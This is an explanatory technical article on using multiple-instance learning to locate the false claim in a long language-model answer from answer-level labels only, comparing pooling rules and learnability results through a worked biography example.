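# Localizing the false claim inside a long answer using only response-level labels

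## One label for an answer with many claims

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning in which each training label applies to a group of items, and the individual items have no labels. It developed in drug research in the 1990s, where a laboratory test showed whether a molecule worked but not which of its shapes was responsible. Researchers later applied it to photographs, medical slides and documents. With text, the group can be a long answer from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and the items can be the claims in that answer. A grader judges only whether the whole answer contains a falsehood. A model learns from many such judgements to score answers, and many versions of the method also score each claim.

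Claim scores matter to anyone who has to act on the judgement. An editor told only that a two-page biography contains an error must still find it, and has little reason to trust any sentence until then. A score that identified the false sentence would save most of that work, but one that flagged a true sentence instead would mislead the editor, which may be worse than having no score.

### What labels cost

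Response-level labels, which give one judgement per answer, are often a by-product of something else. Many question sets come with reference answers, software comes with tests that pass or fail, and users complain. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used four sets of short factual questions with reference answers, and had an outside language model label each response as factual or hallucinated ("hallucination" is the field's word for fluent text that is untrue or unsupported). In the system card, or safety report, for its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI describes a test based on user complaints, which reuses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

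Marking the false span, the exact stretch of text at fault, takes more labour. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) puts the cost of the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a dataset with hand-marked errors, at roughly $3,000. That part holds about 5,900 answers, so each cost about fifty cents, which is affordable. The quality of the marks is a bigger worry. RAGTruth used two annotators per answer, and their consistency was 91.8% for whole responses but 78.8% for spans. Specialist material also takes far more time. For *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations by AI agents that do legal work, two experts spent about 170 to 250 hours in total.

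Labeling spans gets expensive when nobody knows the truth in advance, but some evidence suggests that it can otherwise take little extra time or money. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 455 seconds per pair of responses when they marked the passages they liked and disliked, and 419 seconds when they only picked the better response. They had to read a hard question and two long responses either way, and they did not have to check facts to mark what they liked. Rykov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the errors in about 70,000 answers for an estimated $535, with a Wikipedia passage and a correct answer to compare each one against.

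Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied one such case, research reports by AI agents that search the literature. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying just one can take hours. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, and hid among them some claims already known to be true or false. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least close to a quarter of the errors.

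Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI outputs that are too long or too hard for people to check in full. Its methods make better use of limited human attention through AI assistance or a careful choice of what to inspect. The study by Huang and colleagues gives some reason to think this can work. AI agents disputed particular labels and supplied evidence, the specialists ruled only on the disputes, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds. However, the specialists received an argument with each disputed claim, and a score that only flags a sentence would give them less information.

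### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

Researchers in multiple-instance learning call the labelled group a *bag* and each item in it an *instance*. A bag is *positive* if it contains what they are looking for. Here that is a false claim, so a positive label means the answer contains an error.

Write the bag as B = {x₁, …, xₙ}, and let y(xᵢ) be 1 if claim xᵢ is false and 0 if it is true. The standard assumption is then

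y(B) = max y(xᵢ), taken over all i from 1 to n.

The formula takes the largest instance label, and each label is 0 or 1, so a single false claim makes the whole answer positive, and an answer without any is negative. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, write the same rule as a chain of logical "or"s. The learner receives y(B) for every training answer but never y(xᵢ).

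A negative label carries much more information than a positive one. If a four-claim answer is labeled negative, all four claims are true. A positive label means that at least one is false, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of true and false claims. Raff and Holt (2023) point out in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* that one therefore cannot swap the labels, as one could in ordinary classification. Swapping them here would mean that an answer counts as true if at least one of its claims is true.

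An invented example shows how labels on several answers can help narrow down which claim is false. Suppose a language model has written four short texts about a bridge engineer, Ines Kolbe. The longest, a biography, claims that Kolbe was born in Graz, studied in Zurich, designed the Arlen viaduct and retired in 1946. The claim about the viaduct is false. The grader knows Kolbe's life well but records only one label per text.

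| Answer | Claims in it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | birth, studies, viaduct, retirement | positive |
| 2 | birth, studies | negative |
| 3 | viaduct, teaching in Vienna | positive |
| 4 | retirement, teaching in Vienna | negative |

Answer 1 alone leaves the 15 candidates. Answer 2 shows that the birth and studies claims are true, which leaves three candidates: the viaduct claim is false, the retirement claim is false, or both are. Answer 3 suggests that the viaduct claim is false, since that alone would explain both positive labels, but doesn't prove it. The labels would be the same if the viaduct claim were true and the retirement and teaching claims were both false. Answer 4 shows that the retirement claim is true, so the viaduct claim must be false. Answers 1, 2 and 4 would have proved this without answer 3. The negative labels eliminate the candidates, so a learner with mostly positive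 labels must rely on a preference for simple explanations.

The elimination depends on which claims appear together in the same answers. If the viaduct claim and the retirement claim had always appeared together, no number of labels would have shown which was false. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, warn of a milder form of this problem, in which a learner is more likely to treat a harmless instance as positive if it often appears in the same bags as a positive one.

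It also depends on the grader. If a hurried grader had passed answer 3 and there were no answer 4, the viaduct claim would count as true, and the retirement claim would be identified as the false one in answer 1. A single missed error could cause this, and Carbonneau and colleagues note that methods built on the standard assumption rely heavily on correct bag labels.

Real answers rarely repeat a claim word for word, so a learner uses numerical features of each claim to give similar claims similar scores. It then has to estimate statistically what could be worked out exactly in the Kolbe case.

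### Other rules that graders follow

A grader need not mark an answer bad because of a single false claim. Foulds and Frank collected the other rules that researchers had used, often without stating them, and several closely resemble ways of grading text. Most of these rules depend on N(c), the number of instances of a certain kind c in the bag.

A *presence-based* rule makes the bag positive if N(c) ≥ 1 for every kind c on a list. Foulds and Frank illustrate it with photographs. A beach scene needs both sand and water, since sand alone may be a desert and water alone the open sea. A contradiction is the equivalent in text. For example, one sentence states that Kolbe left Vienna for good in 1920, and another that she lectured there in 1931. A grader who checks only for consistency would pass either sentence alone but fail an answer that contains both. The elimination method used above would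 clear each sentence separately and miss the fault, which lies in the pair.

A *threshold-based* rule raises the minimum from one to t, so that N(c) ≥ t. Fujikawa and Sato use a proportional version for LongFact++, a set of long answers with labels on names, dates and other entities. They count an answer as hallucinated when at least 10% of its entity spans lack support. An answer with three unsupported spans out of 40 therefore gets a negative label, so a negative label no longer means that every claim is true.

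A response's label can also depend on a severity threshold. OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 generation of models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows both the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. For the older model o3, these were 12.7% and 22.0%. An answer with only minor mistakes would count as clean under the second measure, so using that measure as a training label would teach the learner that those mistakes are true.

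A *count-based* rule adds an upper limit, t ≤ N(c) ≤ z. For example, if an editor wants between two and five sources in an answer, an answer with seven fails even if nothing is wrong with any of them.

The *collective* assumption drops the idea of a decisive instance altogether. Every instance contributes equally, and the probability that the bag is positive is the average over its instances:

Pr(positive | B) = (1/n) · Σ Pr(positive | xᵢ).

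This suits an answer that a user has marked down for its general quality, say because it is vague and padded throughout. It then makes little sense to ask which claim caused the bad mark. Foulds and Frank also describe a weighted average, which comes very close to the standard assumption if positive instances get large weights and the others get weights near zero.

In *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008) call the decisive item a "key instance" and observe that it is generally difficult to know which assumption best fits a real task. This is somewhat easier to know for graded text than for molecules, because graders usually work from written instructions, which either require them to fail an answer for any false claim or do not. Users who click thumbs-down have no such instructions, so a dataset built on their clicks probably mixes several rules.

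### What counts as an instance

Someone has to decide how to divide an answer into instances, and that choice limits how precisely a method can locate a false claim.

The smallest instance usually chosen is the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as one unit. Fujikawa and Sato use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer as instances. These are the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each token. With this choice, they don't have to split the answer into claims. However, a token such as "1946" is neither true nor false by itself. Its hidden state is informative because it also reflects the text before it, so a high score at the end of a sentence may come from an error near the start.

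People want to check *claims*, but another model usually has to extract them, and it may split a sentence badly or misidentify who "she" refers to. Huang and colleagues labeled whole *sentences* to avoid noise from imperfect extraction. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or cannot be settled, the entire sentence takes that label, which applies the standard assumption within a sentence instead of within an answer. When a sentence with five facts gets such a label, the label doesn't show which facts are responsible.

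In a mathematical solution or an agent's run, the natural unit is the *step*, meaning one line of a derivation or one action. A related choice is the *prefix*, the text from the beginning through a given step. If prefix k is labeled 1 when any of the first k steps is wrong and 0 otherwise, the first 1 marks the first wrong step, and every later prefix is also labeled 1. For example, if a solution has five steps and the first error is in step 3, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

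The choice also affects how a method scores against human annotations. According to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error, including correct words, rather than only the wrong words. A detector that highlights only a wrong date can then lose points for being more exact than the annotator.

Some errors, such as omissions, have no location at any of these sizes. Suppose Kolbe lost her licence after a fatal collapse, and an answer gives her birth, studies and retirement without mentioning either. Every claim is true, but a grader instructed to fail misleading answers will still mark the answer positive. The standard assumption then implies that the answer contains a false claim, though it has none, so training on the label raises the score of some true claim. One remedy is to add instances for things the answer should contain,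 such as "mentions the collapse", but someone has to list these for each question.

Other errors can be located only if the instances are large enough. Huang and colleagues sorted the mistakes of real research agents and found that the agents had neglected qualifiers and merged separate facts into misleading claims. If an agent leaves out "in mice", an editor can point to the sentence that needs it, even though no token in that sentence is wrong.

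### Classifying the answer and locating the claim

*Classification* of the bag means deciding whether an answer contains a falsehood, while *localization* means identifying the false claim. Under the standard assumption, a method that labels every claim correctly also labels every answer correctly, because y(B) follows from the values y(xᵢ). But a method can label an answer correctly while mislabeling its claims. For example, a model that gives the retirement claim in answer 1 a high score and the viaduct claim a low one reaches the right verdict on that answer for the wrong reason. The training data would reveal this mistake only if it included an answer like answer 4, which contains the retirement claim and is negative.

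On clean answers, a model can also judge the claims well but the answers badly. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a model that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag is 99% accurate on those instances but 0% accurate on the bags, because one false alarm makes a bag positive. They conclude from earlier comparisons of methods that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances. Most methods in their survey were designed to classify bags.

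OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations similarly measure whether a model's new answer contains any error separately from whether it repeats the particular error that the user reported. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's answers contained errors only slightly less often than its predecessor's, but they repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Most of the drop in repeated errors would not show up in the answer-level figure alone.

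Measuring localization requires labels on individual instances, and Carbonneau and colleagues list the scarcity of benchmarks with such labels among the obstacles to better methods. Response-level labels can replace marked spans in training, but to check the resulting claim scores, researchers must still have some spans marked or plant the errors themselves, as Huang and colleagues did.

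## How a learner turns answer labels into claim scores

Most methods produce claim scores as a step toward predicting the label of the whole answer. A model scores each claim, a rule combines the scores into one prediction for the answer, and training adjusts the model until its predictions agree with the graders' labels. No step checks a claim's score against whether that claim is true, so what the scores measure depends heavily on the combining rule, known as *pooling*.

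### The training loop

In answer 1 of the Kolbe example, only the viaduct claim is false. Training starts with an *encoder*, usually a language model, which turns each claim into a list of numbers hᵢ called an embedding. A small classifier then turns each embedding into a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the claim is false. Partway through training, the four scores might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3.

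Pooling combines these into an answer score ŷ, and a loss function compares ŷ with the label y, which is 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ).

The loss is near zero when ŷ is close to the label and grows without limit as ŷ approaches the opposite value. Finally, the learner calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each claim score rose slightly, and uses it to adjust the classifier and encoder so that the loss falls. It then repeats these steps with other answers.

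By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for claim i is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂pᵢ = (∂L/∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ/∂pᵢ).

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, use this split to compare pooling rules for detecting sounds in recordings that are labeled with the sounds they contain, such as a bicycle, but not with when those sounds occur. The first factor is −1/ŷ for a positive bag and 1/(1 − ŷ) for a negative one, so it is the same for every claim in an answer. The second factor can differ between claims and depends only on the pooling rule. Taking the mean of the scores divides the gradient equally among the four Kolbe claims, while taking the maximum gives all of it to the viaduct claim.

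Adjusting the model for one claim also changes the scores of similar claims in other answers, so training on a negative answer can correct a mistake the model made on a positive one.

### Choosing a witness

Some older methods identify false claims by choosing a label for each claim directly. In *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann adapted the support vector machine, a standard classifier that computes f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b for each item and classifies the item by the sign of f(x). Training picks w and b to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes.

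Their first version, mi-SVM, treats the unknown claim labels as something to solve for along with w and b. With labels yᵢ of +1 for false and −1 for true, it minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ measures how far claim i falls short of the gap, and C sets the penalty for that. The labels must also obey the standard assumption. Trying all the permitted labelings would take too long, so the method alternates between two tasks:

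1. Label every claim in every positive answer as false.
2. Train an ordinary support vector machine on these labels.
3. Relabel each claim in the positive answers by the sign of f. If an answer has no false claim left, label its highest-scoring claim as false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

With the four example scores and a cut-off of 0.5, step 3 would leave only the viaduct claim labeled false. The next round would use the birth, studies and retirement claims as examples of true ones.

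The second version, MI-SVM, represents each positive answer by a single claim, its "witness". It first trains on the average of the answer's claim embeddings, then replaces that average with the highest-scoring claim and retrains, repeating until the witnesses stop changing. The viaduct claim would become the witness for answer 1, and the other three claims in that answer would no longer affect training.

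Andrews and colleagues suggest MI-SVM for classifying new bags and mi-SVM for classifying instances. Their experiments could not test the advice about instances, because they measured accuracy only on whole bags, including medical documents split into passages of up to 50 words. They also found that both methods could get stuck in local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist. For example, if the retirement claim scored highest in the first round, MI-SVM would train on it as a false claim, which would tend to keep its score high in the second round.

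### Mean, max and top-k pooling

Max pooling applies the witness idea during training. It sets ŷ = max pᵢ, which is 0.9 for the example, so it follows the standard assumption exactly. Only the highest-scoring claim receives a gradient, which raises its score in a positive answer and lowers it in a negative one. Both updates are sensible, but if an answer contains two false claims, the lower-scoring one gets no direct signal. Max pooling can also fail badly when the instances are prefixes, because the last prefix alone is enough to predict the label.

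Mean pooling sets ŷ = (1/n) Σ pᵢ, or 0.375 for the example, and gives every claim a gradient of 1/n. This builds the collective assumption into training. It correctly lowers every score on a negative answer, but on a positive answer it raises every score and penalizes a model that scores the claims correctly. If the scores were a perfect 0, 0, 1 and 0, the answer score would be only 0.25, and the quickest way to reduce the loss would be to raise the scores of the three true claims. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, call the mean a bad choice for combining instance scores but allow that it can work for combining embeddings.

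Top-k pooling averages the k highest scores, so it equals max pooling when k = 1 and mean pooling when k = n. With k = 2, the pooled score in the example is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, and the viaduct and retirement claims receive equal training signal. Choosing k means guessing how many false claims a bad answer contains. If k is too high, training raises the scores of some true claims, and if it is too low, some false claims get no signal.

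### Noisy-or and diverse density

Noisy-or pooling treats the claim scores as probabilities of independent events and computes the probability that at least one claim is false:

ŷ = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.95.

The gradient for a claim is the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other claims. The viaduct claim gets a large gradient because the other three scores are low and do not explain the positive label. On a negative answer, the loss is −Σ log(1 − pᵢ), the same as if the grader had marked each claim as true. This fits the standard assumption that a negative answer contains no false claims.

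The table shows ∂ŷ/∂pᵢ for the four rules so far. Dividing a row by ŷ gives how strongly a positive label pushes each score up.

| Rule | Answer score | Birth (0.1) | Studies (0.2) | Viaduct (0.9) | Retirement (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy-or | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

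Noisy-or works poorly on large bags, even though it looks like the best of these. If an answer has 40 claims and each scores 0.05, the answer score is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87. The model has then classified a positive answer correctly without flagging any claim in it, and little gradient remains to change that. Noisy-or also assumes that scores are independent. If one mistake raises the scores of six neighboring tokens, noisy-or counts that mistake six times, so a false alarm on a clean answer is penalized too heavily.

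Wang, Li and Metze (2018) found both problems in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*. They trained speech recognizers on labels that listed the phonemes, or basic speech sounds, in each utterance without their order or timing. Max pooling reached a phoneme error rate of 40.7%, while noisy-or was at 91.5% and output almost nothing. On recordings of vehicles and warning sounds, the two rules were about equally good at naming the sounds present, with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 50.1% for max and 49.6% for noisy-or. Noisy-or was worse at locating the sounds, with an F1 for one-second segments of 40.9% against 45.8% for max pooling, even when both rules' cut-offs were tuned on the test recordings.

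*A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, by Maron and Lozano-Perez, made early use of noisy-or in its *diverse density* method. The method looks for a single point t in feature space that is near at least one instance from every positive bag and far from all instances in negative bags, without using a separate scoring model. An instance x matches t with probability exp(−‖x − t‖²). Noisy-or gives the probability that at least one instance in a positive bag matches, while for a negative bag the method uses the probability that none does. The diverse density of t is the product of these probabilities over all bags.

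The search starts at each instance in the positive bags, since one of these probably lies close to the best point, and climbs toward higher values. It also learns how much each feature should count. In the Kolbe example, t would end up near the viaduct claim, which appears in both positive answers and in no negative one. The method was designed with drug molecules in mind, where one shape fits the target, but false claims on unrelated subjects probably do not cluster around one point unless the features capture something about truth. A single negative instance close to t can also bring the product near zero, and a grader who misses an error would supply such an instance.

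### Weights that depend on the scores

Softmax-weighted-sum pooling is a compromise between mean and max that gives every claim some gradient. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, proposed it for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution, from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. The formula is

ŷ = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

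The weights sum to one, and higher-scoring claims get larger weights, by an amount that depends on the temperature α. The rule approaches max pooling as α approaches zero and mean pooling as α grows. At α = 0.2, the weights for the four claims are 0.02, 0.03, 0.91 and 0.05, and the answer score is 0.84. At α = 1, they are 0.18, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.22, and the answer score is 0.48.

The right temperature depends on the length of the answer. At temperature 1, a claim that scores 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of a claim that scores 0. If a model correctly gave 1 to the single false claim in a 40-claim answer and 0 to the rest, the answer score would be about 0.07, and training would heavily penalize these correct scores. At temperature 0.2, the same claim scores give an answer score of 0.79. But with 400 instances, a realistic number when each token is an instance, even temperature 0.2 gives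 only 0.27. Jia and colleagues worked with bags of at most a few dozen steps, and they leave open whether the rule works for much larger bags.

A related rule, linear softmax, uses the scores themselves as weights, so that ŷ = Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ, which is 0.63 for the example. Its gradient, (2pᵢ − ŷ)/Σpⱼ, is negative for any claim scoring less than half of ŷ, so a positive label raises the viaduct score and lowers the other three. Wang and colleagues consider this ideal under the standard assumption because it drives scores toward 0 or 1, but it helps only if the right claim already scores highest. The fixed formula also cannot adapt to sounds of very different lengths, according to a follow-up, *Power pooling* (2020). *Power pooling* makes the rule adaptive and reports better results on two datasets, both for whole recordings and for finer time scales. The same difficulty could arise in text, where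 a false span may be a single date or several sentences.

### Attention weights

In the rules above, each claim gets a score before pooling. Attention pooling, introduced to this field in its now-standard form by Ilse and colleagues, combines the embeddings first and classifies the result:

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ) and uᵢ = wᵀ tanh(V hᵢ).

A classifier g then computes the answer score, ŷ = g(z). The model learns the vector w and the matrix V, so it can adapt the weights to the task. A "gated" version multiplies tanh(V hᵢ), element by element, by a second learned term, sigmoid(U hᵢ), because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and may not capture complicated relations.

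After training, people often display the attention weights as a map of the evidence. *GCE-MIL* (2026), a paper on tissue slides, objects that this confuses classification accuracy with quality of evidence, since training optimizes the weights only for accuracy. Ilse and colleagues themselves describe the weights as a proxy for instance scores.

An attention weight differs from a probability of falsehood in two main ways. First, the weights in an answer always sum to one, so some claim must have the highest weight even in a completely true answer, and ten equally blatant falsehoods in one answer might each get only 0.1. Second, a weight doesn't show whether a claim counts toward a "true" or "false" label, because it scales the claim's embedding before the classifier determines that direction.

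Suppose the classifier is linear, so that each claim adds aᵢsᵢ to the total evidence for a positive label, where sᵢ is the classifier's output for that claim's embedding alone. Let the values for the four Kolbe claims be as follows:

| Claim | Attention weight aᵢ | Classifier output sᵢ | Contribution aᵢsᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Studies | 0.60 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Viaduct | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
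| Retirement | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.6, which corresponds to an answer score of about 0.65, so the model correctly predicts a positive label. But the studies claim has the highest weight, even though it is true and counts against that label, so an editor who used the attention map would check the wrong sentence first.

Training naturally produces such weights. In this linear case, raising uᵢ changes the current total evidence, s̄, at a rate of aᵢ(sᵢ − s̄). Attention therefore shifts toward claims with strong evidence of falsehood on positive answers and strong evidence of truth on negative ones, since these bring the prediction closer to the label. Because the same weights are used for both kinds of answer, a claim can attract attention for either reason. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) found this pattern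 on tissue slides. Attention formed a U when plotted against each patch's positivity score, with high values for both clearly cancerous and clearly healthy tissue.

With a nonlinear classifier, the contributions are no longer simply additive. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can then still affect the prediction substantially.

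Researchers have proposed ways to restore the missing sign. *Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) combines each region's attention with a separate prediction score after training. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) changes the training itself by adding a second set of attention weights, which must stay close to the first while leading to a different prediction. The first set is meant to show evidence for the label and the second evidence against it.

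### Additive and conjunctive pooling

Additive pooling moves the classifier ahead of the final sum. It multiplies each embedding by its attention weight, classifies each product separately, and then adds or averages the results. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, write the average as

ŷ = (1/n) Σ ψ(aᵢhᵢ),

where ψ is the classifier. Here ψ can return any number, positive or negative, and ŷ is an amount of evidence that still has to be converted into a probability. According to *Additive MIL*, the paper that introduced the rule, it makes each region's contribution to the prediction exactly computable. In the Kolbe example, a linear ψ would return the last column of the table above, with 1.8 for the viaduct claim and −1.2 for the studies claim. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using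 Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes converting such values to a scale from 0 to 1, on which anything below 0.5 counts against the label. The studies claim would then get 0.23 and the viaduct claim 0.86.

These are contributions to one prediction, not probabilities that the claims are false. Because the attention weights must sum to one, a claim's weight depends on the rest of the answer. If the viaduct claim appeared among 40 others with similar weights, its contribution would shrink even though it was no less false. A single cut-off for flagging claims would therefore work differently in short and long answers.

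Conjunctive pooling avoids this by keeping the weight out of the classifier's input. One part of the model computes a weight aᵢ from the embedding, another computes a score pᵢ = ψ(hᵢ) from the same embedding, and the rule multiplies the two only afterwards:

ŷ = Σ aᵢpᵢ.

This version uses weights that sum to one. Early and colleagues, who named the rule, let each weight range from 0 to 1 instead and divide the sum by n. They expected separating attention from classification to make the classifier more robust, since it could no longer rely on the attention weights to alter the embeddings first. A claim now keeps its score when other claims are added to the answer, provided its embedding does not change. In text the embedding often does change, because a language model's hidden state also reflects the preceding words. Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for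 Instances?*, use the difference between weighting embeddings and weighting predictions to prove which rules can learn instance labels.

Because weights and scores are separate, training on a negative answer may leave a wrong claim score uncorrected. Suppose a clean answer contains the retirement claim, with a mistaken score of 0.9. Training can reduce the loss by lowering that score, or by moving weight away from the claim and leaving the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues derived this problem from the gradients of a rule they call attention pooling. The rule applies learned weights to predictions, so in the later terminology it is conjunctive. They also observed the problem in a recording with no bus in it. The weight was concentrated where the bus scores were low, and high bus scores elsewhere went uncorrected. Early and colleagues explain predictions with the product aᵢpᵢ, which would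 hide many such false alarms, but a user who reads pᵢ alone would still see them.

Wang and colleagues also compared their five rules on the task with 17 vehicle and warning sounds. They trained on about 50,000 ten-second clips with clip-level labels and tested on 488 clips with the times of the sounds marked. The figures are percentages, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Rule | F1 for whole clips | Precision for one-second segments | Recall for segments | F1 for segments |
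|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, temperature 1 | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Learned weights on predictions | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

Apart from max pooling, the rules score within 1.5 points of each other on whole clips, so clip-level accuracy would have been a poor way to choose among them. They differ much more in the kinds of mistakes they make when locating sounds. Max pooling missed most of the segments it should have found, as expected if only one moment per clip receives a gradient. The mean found many more but produced three times as many false alarms. With two million training clips, the mean had the highest segment F1, at 46.8%, but still produced far more false alarms than linear softmax. For an editor, the better rule depends on whether a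 false alarm or a missed error is worse.

### Blame that reinforces itself

Rules that give more weight to higher scores can lock in an early mistake. Suppose that near the start of training the model scores the last two Kolbe claims the wrong way round, giving 0.3 to the false viaduct claim and 0.9 to the true retirement claim. Softmax-weighted-sum pooling at temperature 0.2 still gives the answer a score of 0.84, which agrees with the positive label.

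Under this rule a claim's score affects ŷ in two ways. It enters the sum directly, multiplied by its weight, and it also changes the weights, since a higher score takes weight from the other claims. The full derivative, as Jia and colleagues give it, includes both effects:

∂ŷ/∂pᵢ = wᵢ + (wᵢ/α)(pᵢ − ŷ).

The second term is positive for claims that score above ŷ and negative for those below. Dividing by α makes it large at low temperatures. If pᵢ is less than ŷ − α, the second term outweighs the first and the derivative becomes negative.

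Jia and colleagues remove the second term with a *stop-gradient*. The program computes the weights as usual when it makes a prediction, but treats them as constants when it calculates the gradient. What remains is

∂ŷ/∂pᵢ = wᵢ.

The two versions assign blame as follows:

| Claim | Score | Full derivative | With stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth (true) | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Studies (true) | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
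| Viaduct (false) | 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Retirement (true) | 0.9 | 1.18 | 0.91 |

With the full derivative, the positive label pushes the false claim's score down and pushes the score of the claim wrongly flagged as false further up. With the stop-gradient, the viaduct claim's score at least moves in the right direction. The stop-gradient affects only how the model learns. For any set of claim scores, the answer score and the loss stay the same, so the best possible solution does too. Jia and colleagues point out that their theory describes that solution but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

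Attention pooling has a similar feedback effect. *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* (Du, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that training shifts the attention parameters toward the features of instances that the model currently judges more consistent with the bag's label than the bag as a whole. If those judgements are wrong, attention shifts toward the wrong instances. Training the encoder at the same time makes this worse, because the embeddings keep changing while the attention parameters remain tuned to old ones. In one of the paper's tests, on bags of photographs, a model that started with a well-trained encoder ended up no better than random guessing on single images.

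The stop-gradient alone does not correct the mistake, because the retirement claim still gets about 20 times as much upward push from answer 1 as the viaduct claim does. The correction must come from a clean answer that repeats the retirement claim, such as answer 4. If answer 4's other claim, about teaching in Vienna, scores 0.1, the answer score is about 0.89 and the loss is large. Answer 4 then pushes the retirement score down about eight times as hard as answer 1 pushes it up. As the retirement score falls, it no longer explains answer 1's positive label, so more of the upward push from answer 1 goes to the viaduct claim.

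## What theory says can be recovered from answer labels

Answer labels may not contain enough information to locate a false claim. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives an example in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag label is then positive, so a learner that sees only those labels cannot tell the two kinds of instance apart. On such data, a model that called every answer false would judge every answer correctly without learning anything about the individual claims.

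### Which claims the labels settle

The same problem can affect a single claim. If every answer that mentioned Kolbe's retirement also contained a false claim, even a different one each time, those answers would be positive whether or not the retirement claim was true.

If the grader is accurate and follows the standard assumption, the labels prove a claim true only if it appears in at least one clean answer, and false only if it appears in a positive answer whose other claims all appear in clean answers. The labels don't determine whether any other claim is true.

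To go further, a learner needs assumptions about how claims combine in answers or about which claims are similar. The positive results below differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Independent claims

Learning theorists often ask whether a task is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. A task is PAC-learnable if some method, given enough random examples, will very probably find a rule with an error rate close to the best possible.

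The classic positive result for individual instances dates from 1998. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that learning from bags reduces to learning from single instances with *one-sided noise*, where only one of the two classes ever gets wrong labels. The result assumes that all instances are independent draws from one distribution. Applied to text, the reduction runs as follows:

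1. Pick one claim at random from each answer and discard the rest.
2. Give that claim the label of its answer.
3. Train a learner that tolerates one-sided noise on these labeled claims.

A false claim always gets the right label in step 2, because it makes its answer positive. A true claim gets the wrong label whenever at least one of the other n − 1 claims is false. If each claim is false with probability p, this happens with probability

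η = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Independence makes η the same for every true claim, so no kind of true claim is more likely than another to get a wrong label. A learner can therefore average out the wrong labels.

Label noise grows quickly with answer length. If 2% of claims are false, a true claim gets the wrong label 17% of the time in ten-claim answers and 86% of the time in 100-claim answers. Two ten-claim answers containing a given true claim are enough for at least a 95% chance that one of them has no false claims. With 100-claim answers, it takes 21.

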